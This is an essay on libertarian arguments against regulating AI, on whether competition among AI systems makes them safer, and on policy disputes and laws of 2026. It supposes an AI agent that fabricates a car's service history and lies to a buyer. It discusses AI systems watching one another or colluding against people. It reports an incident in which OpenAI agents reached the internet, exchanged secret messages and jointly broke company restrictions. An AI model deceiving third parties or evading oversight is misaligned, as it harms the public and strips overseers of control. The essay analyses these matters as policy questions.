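# Libertarian arguments against regulating AI, and whether competition between AI systems makes them safer

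## What is being claimed

Some libertarians and free-market economists hold that governments should write no special rules for artificial intelligence (AI). They think people will be safer if many companies and many AI systems compete under the laws that already apply to everyone. Their opponents want licences for the most capable systems, compulsory tests before release, or a halt to development. Much of this disagreement is an old one about markets and the state. AI adds to it because the competitors may one day include AI systems themselves, which would act for long periods with no person watching and might be more capable than the people they deal with.

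Libertarians think that force should be used only to protect people, property and contracts, and that most state intervention in markets is therefore wrong or harmful. *Who is advocating for regulations?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, distinguishes those who object that intervention violates a person's sovereignty, regardless of its consequences, from those who object that its side effects usually outweigh its benefits. Few in either group want no state at all. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who describes himself as a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy, calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity" in *Before Leviathan Wakes*. The science-fiction writer David Brin complained in a 2016 blog post that it was a "rampant misinterpretation" to think that Friedrich Hayek, an economist whom free-market writers revere, favoured zero regulation.

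A typical libertarian distrusts regulation but accepts liability, contract law, and criminal law on theft and fraud. Regulation means rules that a government sets in advance and enforces with penalties, such as licences, mandatory tests, reporting duties, and bans. Liability means the duty to compensate people who have been harmed, which courts enforce after the harm has occurred.

### Two theses in one argument

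The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, contributed an essay to a collection on AI and democracy. Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* summarizes his thesis as "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy." The essay's conclusion, reprinted on a law blog in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, starts from a warning by another economist, Daron Acemoglu, that social and economic relations are so complex that disrupting them can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences. Cochrane agrees but draws the opposite conclusion, because regulators cannot foresee the consequences either and have no means of preventing them. He grants that AI is not perfectly safe and that some of the changes will be for the worse. His remedy is competition, a government that enforces the rule of law, and a press, universities and civil society that catch problems as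 they occur.

On a 2026 podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Cochrane also argued that anyone who wants a rule should document a market failure, show how the rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. He said that no regulator told Orville Wright which way to put the flaps, even though aeroplanes were dangerous at first too.

None of this depends on how many AI systems there are. The claims about multiple systems come from other writers, including the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan. In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* he observes that many factions have built strong models with increasingly similar capabilities, and that the best model has no huge lead. He expects a balance of power between people armed with AI rather than a single dominant system.

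The libertarian argument against regulation and the argument that competition makes AI safer are stronger when combined. Together, they hold that nobody knows enough to write good rules in advance, but that a company whose AI misbehaves loses customers and faces lawsuits. If many AI systems are similarly strong, others can expose or resist a bad one, so its errors stay small enough to correct. On this view, regulation weakens these safeguards because compliance costs fall hardest on small newcomers, which leaves AI development to a few large companies or the state.

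Only that last step connects the argument about government to the argument about competition. Without it, they are two separate theses. Thesis A is that governments should not regulate AI beyond general law. Thesis B is that competition between many AI systems makes them safer or better aligned, where "aligned" means, for now, that they do what people want. Thesis A is advice to governments, while Thesis B is a claim about cause and effect that could be true in a country with heavy regulation or false in a country with none.

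Brin accepts B and rejects A. A reader of his blog wrote that rivalry among AI systems was the best way to deal with their risks, but that "competitive games need rules and referees", and Brin replied that he agreed "at all levels" (Brin 2023, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*). He says markets, courts, science, democracy and sport all depend on rules that people settle through politics and that keep the contest fair by limiting cheating. *All Watched Over* (2026) also argues for spreading AI's power widely and takes the American constitution as its model. It credits the country's survival to checks and balances, which are themselves rules that somebody had to design, and doubts that a centralised route would ever lead to a decentralised future.

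One can also hold A and have no opinion on B. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-journal article, disputes the common belief that fast technological change requires equally fast lawmaking. It argues that people have reflexively called for new statutes and agencies in response to new technologies, from the printing press to generative AI. A reader could accept all of this and still think that a world of many competing AI systems would be dangerous.

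Being a libertarian doesn't commit anyone to A either. Ball writes that he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", but he makes an exception for state rules against catastrophic misuse. His views also fit poorly with B. In July 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reported his argument that a world dominated by models anyone can download could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a dystopian hellscape. (Ball was by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which competes with such models.) The libertarian who wrote the LessWrong post wants regulation because they expect AI to kill everyone without it. Even a low opinion of government doesn't settle the matter. A contributor to *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Cochrane that detailed regulation would probably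 go badly, and therefore prefers an international pause on AI development, which would require less technical competence from officials.

### Three things called competition

In this debate, "competition" can mean at least three arrangements, and people who defend one often cite evidence about another. Cochrane uses the word even more loosely. According to Stanford's summary, he trusts free competition in civil society, the media and academia, which is rivalry among people and institutions.

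The most familiar of the three is competition for customers, in which providers, the companies that offer AI models to users, try to win subscribers from one another. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) models this with a user who consults several AI systems whose makers all want something slightly different from what the user wants. This competition is supposed to prevent a company from selling AI that serves the company at the user's expense.

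A second arrangement is trade under law. AI agents (systems that take actions over many steps) buy, sell, hire and make contracts on their own behalf, with people and with one another, and courts settle the disputes. People would not need to approve of the systems' goals, any more than a shopkeeper needs to share a customer's religion. Trade under law is supposed to make peaceful exchange an easier way for powerful AI systems to achieve their goals, and so prevent them from taking people's property or lives by force.

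Mutual watching means that AI systems check one another's conduct and report or block any misconduct they find. Brin's essay *Give Every AI a Soul* describes AI systems "tattling or whistle-blowing on each other". This is supposed to prevent any one AI system from deceiving people or gathering power unnoticed.

These arrangements need different things to work. Competition for customers needs buyers who can tell a good product from a bad one and can leave. Trade under law needs courts that can enforce a judgment against a party much cleverer than the judge, which is a demanding requirement. Mutual monitoring needs systems close enough in ability to detect each other's deception, and some reason for them not to collude against the people who rely on them.

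Competition between companies and checks between AI systems can also exist separately in practice. Two companies may compete hard for the same subscribers without giving either company's model a reason to report the other's misconduct. A company with no rivals could set two of its own models to audit each other. Evidence that customers punish bad chatbots is therefore of little use in judging whether AI systems would expose a conspiracy.

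All three assume that there will be several powerful AI systems, and that this will last. A future in which several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power is called multipolar. The opposite is a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival can resist. A government that took over every advanced AI project would also be a singleton, and Ball calls state monopoly of the technology "the ultimate dystopia to avoid". *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post connected with the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI, treats the two as ends of a range. At one end, a global authority controls one superintelligent system and polices everyone else. At the other, many people, AI agents and mixtures of the two cooperate through shared institutions and norms. A handful of rival national projects would fall somewhere between.

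Srinivasan predicts a multipolar future, based on what he sees in the market. That is separate from claiming that the future should be multipolar. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* claims only that such futures have been studied too little. It warns that many actors could hold civilisation-threatening weapons if power is spread out, but that one set of values could rule permanently if it is not.

### Aligned with whom?

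Under Thesis B, AI will be "better aligned", but the phrase is incomplete because it doesn't specify with whom. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what a specified party wants, so the same behaviour can be well aligned with one party and badly aligned with another.

A user's interests can differ from those of the developer, the company that trains the model. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants the best treatment for each patient and asks an AI system for help choosing it. Other things being equal, the model recommends better treatments, but its recommendations are also biased towards drugs from the company that built or sponsored it. The model may be perfectly aligned with its developer, but the doctor would still be right to complain. Collina and colleagues also cite the worry that developers train models to nudge users towards the developers'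 own politics.

A model can also miss the user's wishes because its developer tries to give users what they want but fails, since training is hard and its results vary. Which explanation applies matters for thesis B, even if doctors might not care, because losing customers gives a company a motive to do better, but motive alone doesn't teach it how.

Discussions of alignment leave out the public more often than any other party. Suppose a man asks an AI agent to sell his car, which he knows has faulty brakes. The agent writes an appealing advertisement, invents a service history, lies in answer to the buyer's questions and collects the money. It is very well aligned with the user but very badly aligned with the public, which includes the buyer and everyone else on the road. It is misaligned with a developer that forbids fraud in its terms of use and means it, but largely aligned with one that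 wants only the monthly fee and expects no lawsuit.

Competition for customers does not protect this buyer, who was never the AI company's customer. It may even hurt the buyer, since a dishonest seller will choose an agent that is willing to deceive over one that refuses. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. Libertarians can fairly reply that fraud is already a crime and that the buyer can sue. But that reply relies on the courts, so it supports the case for general law rather than the claim that competition aligned the agent.

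The formal work has the same gap. Collina and colleagues prove that, under conditions they spell out, competition can give a user, whom they call Alice, nearly everything that a perfectly aligned model would have given her. They measure this by Alice's own utility, a number for how well an outcome suits her. If Alice is selling the car, the result covers her interests but not the buyer's.

### The market in late 2026

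One can check Srinivasan's premise that there are many strong models and none has a huge lead, at least for models on sale. Three American companies led in November 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results on coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second as of 17 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 points, one ahead of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

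The rankings change quickly. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found Anthropic and OpenAI models in the top five positions, with Google's best model at 50. The order also depends on who is measuring. On a separate index kept by the research group Epoch AI, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. The Anthropic model did better at programming.

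The makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, rank behind these companies. They matter to thesis B because a company cannot take back weights it has released, and other firms can host and modify the model. Krywko reports that in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model. It still planned to publish the weights, which would let others run the model on their own machines.

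*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag on the day of release has shown no steady trend. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and later 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

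The gap between open and closed models was once much wider. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* gives Llama-2-70B, an early open model, a composite score of 39.9, against 75.7 for its closed contemporary GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o were less than two points apart.

The later figures may make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026, so that 60% of it rested on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, but the new tests also covered different work. All these figures also describe only publicly available models. Raschka notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models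 they kept private, in which case the true lead is longer than three months by an amount outsiders cannot measure.

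## Why libertarians expect AI regulation to do harm

Defenders of Thesis A, that governments should not regulate AI beyond general law, rely on four older arguments, about what regulators know, whom they end up serving, what harm delay does, and what states do with power. These arguments apply to different rules, though people often treat them as one. For example, an argument that is strong against a law that threatens developers with prison may be nearly useless against a law that makes them publish safety plans.

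### Regulators do not know enough

Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is about facts that no single person has. His example is tin. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. A planner who wanted the same result would have to ask all of them about their stocks, substitutes and urgent orders. Much of this information is unwritten, and the rest would be out of date by the time the planner received it.

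Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. The facts needed to judge a rule about AI are scattered among many people, and some of them emerge only when people use the systems.
2. A regulator cannot gather these facts in time to write a good rule.
3. Companies and customers, each acting on what they know, find and correct mistakes faster than a regulator would.

The facts about AI's dangers are less scattered than the facts about tin in Hayek's example. A developer can test whether its model can break into computers, and only a few developers have models for which the answer matters much, so a regulator could ask them. A Hayekian can reply that knowledge of the benefits is still scattered, because a rule about a general-purpose model affects hospitals, schools and small firms that have uses for it no official has thought of. Both points seem right. The knowledge argument is therefore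 stronger against rules about how people may use AI than against rules about a dangerous ability that the developer has already measured.

Not every rule requires a planner's knowledge. Hayek himself wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a competitive economy could accommodate bans on certain poisons and limits on working hours. The libertarian reply is that officials knew which substances were poisonous, whereas definitions in AI become outdated. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, a post for the Cato Institute, Huddleston (2026) compares predicting AI's course in 2026 with predicting the internet's in 1996. Her example of a rule that aged badly is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which at first kept various AI products out of Europe. She still allows for narrow rules that respond to specific problems.

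The premise about correcting mistakes is the weakest, because trial and error works only when people can survive the errors. Engineers learned from aeroplane crashes because each crash left them and the other aeroplanes intact. If a single AI failure could kill most people or put one group permanently in charge, nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

Libertarians answer that regulation is also a form of trial and error, and that a mistake in a national rule applies everywhere at once. That is true, but a legislature can repeal a bad rule. Their answer works only if catastrophe is very unlikely or if regulation would make it more likely. Showing either requires facts about AI, and those can't come from Hayek's essay. Cochrane's version has the same problem. If the consequences of AI are too complex for regulators to foresee, Cochrane can't foresee them either, yet his essay ends, "Relax.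 It's going to be great." The law professor who reprinted the conclusion on The Volokh Conspiracy described himself as somewhat more worried. Cochrane's best defence is his claim that societies will adapt through competition, as they always have. That is reassuring only to the extent that AI resembles what they adapted to before.

### Rules come to serve the companies they restrain

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit, which is known as regulatory capture. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states placed on lorries in the 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many lorries, and tighter where lorries threatened the railways' business.

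Bruce Yandle, another economist, added a second group in 1983. Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without lawful competitors. The Baptists supplied a respectable reason, and the bootleggers had no need to speak. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are company heads who would profit if the government protected a few approved suppliers from start-ups and open-source rivals. (Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups.) The argument runs:

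1. A rule can be worth a great deal to a few companies while costing each member of the public very little, so the companies work harder to influence it.
2. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more on small companies than on large ones.
3. Sincere campaigners give such rules a public justification, which hides who profits.

Nick Gillespie's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*, a June 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, supports the claim about costs with an admission by Mark Zuckerberg. Facing hearings in Congress in 2018, Zuckerberg said that a company as large as Facebook had the resources to follow more rules, and that a company just getting started might find it harder. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) gives figures from privacy law. One study found that 33% fewer new apps than expected entered the European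 market after the GDPR, and an estimate put the cost of complying with California's privacy act at $55 billion. These figures show that broad rules can be expensive and discourage newcomers. But they don't measure what users gained in privacy, and they come from laws that applied to a vast number of businesses, while a law on the most advanced AI models might apply to ten companies.

A legislature can also exempt small companies, so the risk of regulatory capture bears on how rules are designed as much as on whether they should exist. Libertarians reply that exemptions can shrink later, when the industry is still lobbying but the public has stopped paying attention. That is a reason to write the thresholds into the statute and leave the agency little discretion over them.

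Developers also fight rules. Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's AI Act. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light rules. Stigler's followers can reply that companies resist rules that cost them money and seek rules that earn them money. But then the theory favours neither having rules nor having none. If companies can steer governments, they can also steer them into doing nothing, so the absence of a rule may itself be a result of capture, and one has to ask who gains from each proposal.

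Bootleggers can profit from a ban on alcohol whether or not the Baptists are right that drinking is harmful. Yandle's theory predicts which laws will pass and what they will contain, but it can't show that the fears behind them are mistaken, although Andreessen's essay invites that conclusion. Matthew Petti, who opposes AI safety rules in another Reason article, *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), hardly uses the bootlegger argument. He notes that the most dramatic warnings come from inside AI companies and attributes this to an "almost religious belief" in superintelligence that the companies share with their critics. In his account, the supporters of regulation are mostly sincere but would still create an unaccountable monopoly.

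### Delay does harm that nobody sees

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market research group in Washington, popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book of that name. It means that people may build and sell new things by default, and that the law steps in after harm has occurred. Its opposite is the precautionary principle, under which a government limits or bans a technology in advance if the risks seem too great. Thierer and Andrea O'Sullivan applied the idea to AI in *Counterpoint*, a 2018 essay for a computing magazine. Their case comes down to this:

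1. People notice the harm that a new technology does more readily than the good that a delay prevents, so cautious officials delay too much.
2. Courts, insurers and existing agencies can correct most harms after they occur.
3. Nobody can prove a technology safe before people have used it, so a demand for proof works as a ban.

O'Sullivan and Thierer's first example is misoprostol, a drug for stomach ulcers. They say that slow approval by the American drug regulator in the 1980s led to up to 15,000 deaths. Their main example is driverless cars. In a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, a 5% regulatory delay leads to 15,500 additional deaths, and a 25% delay to 112,400. They are right that delay can have unseen victims, and the point also applies to AI that finds drugs or diagnoses disease. But the driverless-car estimates depend on the cars proving much safer than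 human drivers. That is part of what a cautious regulator would want to find out, since harms can be just as invisible as benefits before a technology is in use.

Correcting harm afterwards also requires someone to notice it. In July 2026 the public learned that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A court would have taken longer, and it can't make a company pay more than it owns.

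The usual reply is that a default can have exceptions, and *Counterpoint* contains one. It recommends "targeted, limited, legal measures for truly hard problems" and sets apart "true and immediate threats to society", giving killer robots and other existential threats as examples. When it appeared, the essay treated self-directing AI as far off. Someone who accepts the whole essay but thinks such systems have now arrived could support strict rules for the most capable models and none for the rest. Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, rejects the claim that they have arrived. She says that people have found better solutions to earlier concerns than shutting down innovation.

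A regulator could also ask for evidence in proportion to the danger, much as drug companies test on a few volunteers before many. Libertarians would point out that misoprostol went through such a system. Still, their position in 2026 leaves some room for intermediate arrangements. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026) would confine new governance to clear market failures and to cases where legal uncertainty holds back important development. FINRA is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. In October the White House and several leading companies released voluntary commitments on advanced AI, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called in many ways a positive step. Londono wrote in the Washington Examiner that a light touch does not oblige the government to do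 nothing, but that it should avoid rigid rules that could stifle the technology before anyone understands its benefits.

### Governments misuse the power

Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that private wealth limits political power because dissenters can find someone outside the government to employ them. Writers on the Hollywood blacklist, whom the studios had publicly sworn not to hire, went on selling scripts under other names because producers wanted good scripts. If the state had been the only buyer, they would have had nowhere to go. Robert Higgs added in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew in wars and depressions and never shrank all the way back. For AI the premises are:

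1. An official who can stop a company from selling its models can also punish it for its opinions, or for refusing a demand.
2. Governments keep much of the power they take in an emergency.
3. AI makes surveillance and censorship cheaper, so citizens would find it harder to resist a government that controlled AI than any earlier one.

In 2026, libertarians gained a new example from a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the military could use the company's models. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The terms were so broad that Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, saw no explanation except an attempt to destroy the company. Huddleston (2026), in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, saw a threat to private business and free speech.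 In October, Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argued that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that limiting it is as urgent as limiting the companies.

Still, the case is awkward for Thesis A because Hegseth acted without any AI regulation. He used the government's powers as a buyer of weapons and software, which it would have even if Congress never passed an AI law. Londono asks for more laws, but ones that bind officials. A libertarian can still say that a licensing agency would give officials a second power to use against developers, and that this one would reach every developer, not only those that sell to the military. That argument seems correct, and it is strongest against laws that give officials wide discretion.

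Governments sometimes give power back. In 1978 Congress freed American airlines to set their own fares, and it later abolished the agency that had controlled them. This is consistent with Higgs's claim, which was only that governments don't give back all the power they gain, but it suggests that expiry dates and narrow mandates have some value.

The premise about surveillance and censorship supports less than it seems to, because a state can buy AI without regulating anyone. Duffy writes that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, hours after Hegseth's declaration. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it had secured all the safety terms that Anthropic wanted, plus others. A company's right to refuse may do little to limit a government that can turn to another supplier. Whatever OpenAI's terms are worth,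 having several suppliers made it easier for the government to punish one of them.

Libertarian objections are stronger against outright state ownership. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public should own half of the large AI companies. He also objects to the idea of the government taking shares in them, which Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed. He expects officials who co-own AI systems to decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches get developed. He names broad taxes and "generally applicable regulations" as alternatives, so he too distinguishes between kinds of state action.

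### Two laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), it requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who expose problems. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It caps fines at $1 million per violation and does not require any developer to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

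The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is at the other extreme. It has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. A summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems. It would also pause advanced development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules, after which advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what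 the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

| Argument | Force against SB 53 | Force against the Ban Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed knowledge | Slight | Strong against the definitions and approvals, weaker against the pause |
| Regulatory capture | Slight while small firms are exempt | Slight against the pause, strong against the approvals |
| Permissionless innovation | Slight | Strong, unless superintelligence falls under the exception for existential threats |
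| State power | Moderate | Strong |

Hayek's premises come close to supporting SB 53. If developers have facts that officials and the public lack, a duty to publish them lets others use those facts, and each developer still writes its own safety plan. The Ban Act would require officials to know far more. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that it also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors themselves have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems already in use. This is a serious drafting fault, though the sponsors might welcome the result.

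The pause requires less of officials, as the contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued, but they would face the knowledge problem again when it ends. The new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which requires somebody who knows how to remove them.

Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for the pause, because the leading developers would lose the most from it and the AI workers who endorsed the bill did so as individuals. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer named Swante Scholz, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. In Yandle's terms, the bill has Baptists, who support it on principle, but no bootleggers, who would profit from it, unless one counts foreign developers whose governments declined to join the ban. Capture is a more plausible concern at the approval stage, where a single department, advised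 by a board of AI experts, would decide which companies may sell the most valuable software in the world. Stigler would expect the companies to try to influence both the department and the board. Regulation usually favors large companies, but SB 53 does the opposite because small developers escape its main costs. Anthropic's endorsement of the law in 2025 might suggest a bootlegger's motive, but the law burdens Anthropic more than any start-up.

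Thierer's default gives little reason to object to SB 53, which lets developers release first and explain themselves in writing. The Ban Act directly contradicts the default, so the dispute depends on whether superintelligence is the kind of threat for which *Counterpoint* made its exception. People can oppose the Act without giving a libertarian answer to that question. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants a federal AI agency and thinks a pause of some years may be necessary, but rejects a permanent ban by one country.

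The strongest argument against the Ban Act concerns state power. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, and the new department would monitor advanced systems throughout their existence. Because the bill forbids possession, and people can copy open-weight models onto their own machines, thorough enforcement could mean searching private computers. Petti has such measures in mind when he writes that only tyrannical means could enforce a ban on uncontrolled research. The sponsors compare the penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which answers the charge that 20 years is excessive if one accepts that the danger is similar. But the comparison doesn't address the worry about searches, because open-weight models, unlike nuclear weapons programmes, can be kept on personal computers.

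SB 53 gives officials much less power to abuse. Libertarians may still object to compulsory speech, or fear that reporting duties will grow into heavier regulation. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster implementation of a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Such steps fit Higgs's pattern, but they are a reason to oppose a disclosure law only if that law makes them more likely. It might make them less likely by showing that the companies are careful.

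### Fifty states or one Congress

Writers at Cato and R Street mostly want Congress to override (preempt) state AI laws, although several of the arguments above seem to favour leaving AI policy to the states. State legislatures can try different rules, which is the kind of trial and error Hayek admired, and a bad rule does less damage in one state than nationwide. Dividing power between governments is also an old protection against its abuse. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, nevertheless holds that a federal AI law must be "a unifying, preemptive statute", because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* rejects the comparison of AI with ordinary goods such as pencils and pork bellies.

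A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, gives the best reason for treating AI differently. A farmer can build separate pens for pigs destined for California, but a developer cannot afford to train a separate model for the state. A state that regulates training therefore regulates the whole country, including people who cannot vote there. This argument is persuasive against rules on how developers build models. It is much weaker against SB 53, because filing reports in three states requires more legal work but no additional training runs.

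Overriding state AI laws may also require some federal regulation, which a strict libertarian may not want. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws without replacing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, noted that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it overrides with a federal rule. It added that, under a Supreme Court ruling, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there. On that reading, Congress cannot remove the state laws without regulating AI to some extent itself.

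President Trump has tried to curb state AI laws without going through Congress. DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* describes his executive order of December 2025, which told the commerce secretary to identify state AI laws that conflict with national priorities and to withhold some broadband funding from those states. The Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The department joined xAI's case against Colorado in April 2026, and within days the state agreed to suspend enforcement and the court blocked the law. Colorado's legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025. Huddleston also criticizes the use of executive orders, which she calls impermanent, and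 says that the Constitution leaves any national framework to Congress.

The main attempt in Congress to override state AI laws has been a draft bill of about 300 pages from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the bill would override them for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to the Cato Institute, the White House's framework would spare local zoning and state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

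No general override had passed by early December 2026, and SB 53 remained in force. The November elections changed the outlook. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reports that members of the new Congress favor heavy-handed rules. Those rules would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light ones, and Londono hopes the stand-off will produce a modest law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible.

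## Whether libertarian principles allow imposing a risk of catastrophe

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish developers who have not yet hurt anybody. Many libertarians would call that unjust as well as unwise, because they think the law may use force only against people who violate somebody's rights. But a developer whose system might kill people exposes them to a risk they never agreed to, and libertarians have disagreed for half a century about whether imposing such a risk violates people's rights.

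Killing a person plainly violates their rights. Most people would say that a stranger who plays Russian roulette with someone else's head also violates that person's rights, even if the gun doesn't fire. The same should hold for a gun with a thousand chambers, or a million, unless there is a reason to set a threshold for acceptable risk. A rule without a threshold would forbid driving, since every driver has some chance of killing a pedestrian.

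The chance of catastrophe from AI may not be tiny. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, quotes current and former employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". To compare the libertarian theories, suppose a developer's own engineers estimate a 1% chance that its next model will kill everyone. The company expects large profits and new medicines, and plans to go ahead.

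### Nozick: forbid the act or pay for the risk

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of a minimal state, pictures rights as a line around each person. Nozick asks whether others may cross the line without permission if they pay for the damage afterwards. For acts that only might cross it, he lists three possible rules:

1. The law forbids the act and punishes it, even if nobody gets hurt.
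2. The law allows the act if the person who does it compensates those who actually get hurt.
3. The law allows the act if the person who does it compensates everyone who bears the risk, hurt or not.

He finds no general principle for choosing among them. One could forbid any act for which the probability of harm multiplied by its severity exceeds some threshold. But natural-rights theorists have no obvious place to set the threshold, because they hold that stealing even a penny violates a right.

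He does explain why compensating people after an injury is sometimes not enough. A man who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and won $2,000 in court may think the neighbour was lucky. But if someone tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I will give you $2,000", he will spend the month afraid. People who were afraid but never attacked would get nothing for their fear. Some injuries are also too serious for any payment to make up for, and some people who cause them have no money.

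The developer with the 1% risk cannot rely on compensating the injured, because after the worst outcome nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. Nozick saw part of this problem and wrote that, if money cannot make up for death, the next best thing might be to compensate everyone exposed to the risk. He also described a market in which people sell, while alive, the right to the payment that comes due if somebody kills them. That could work for plane crashes but not for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because no investor would buy a claim that comes due only when the investor is dead too.

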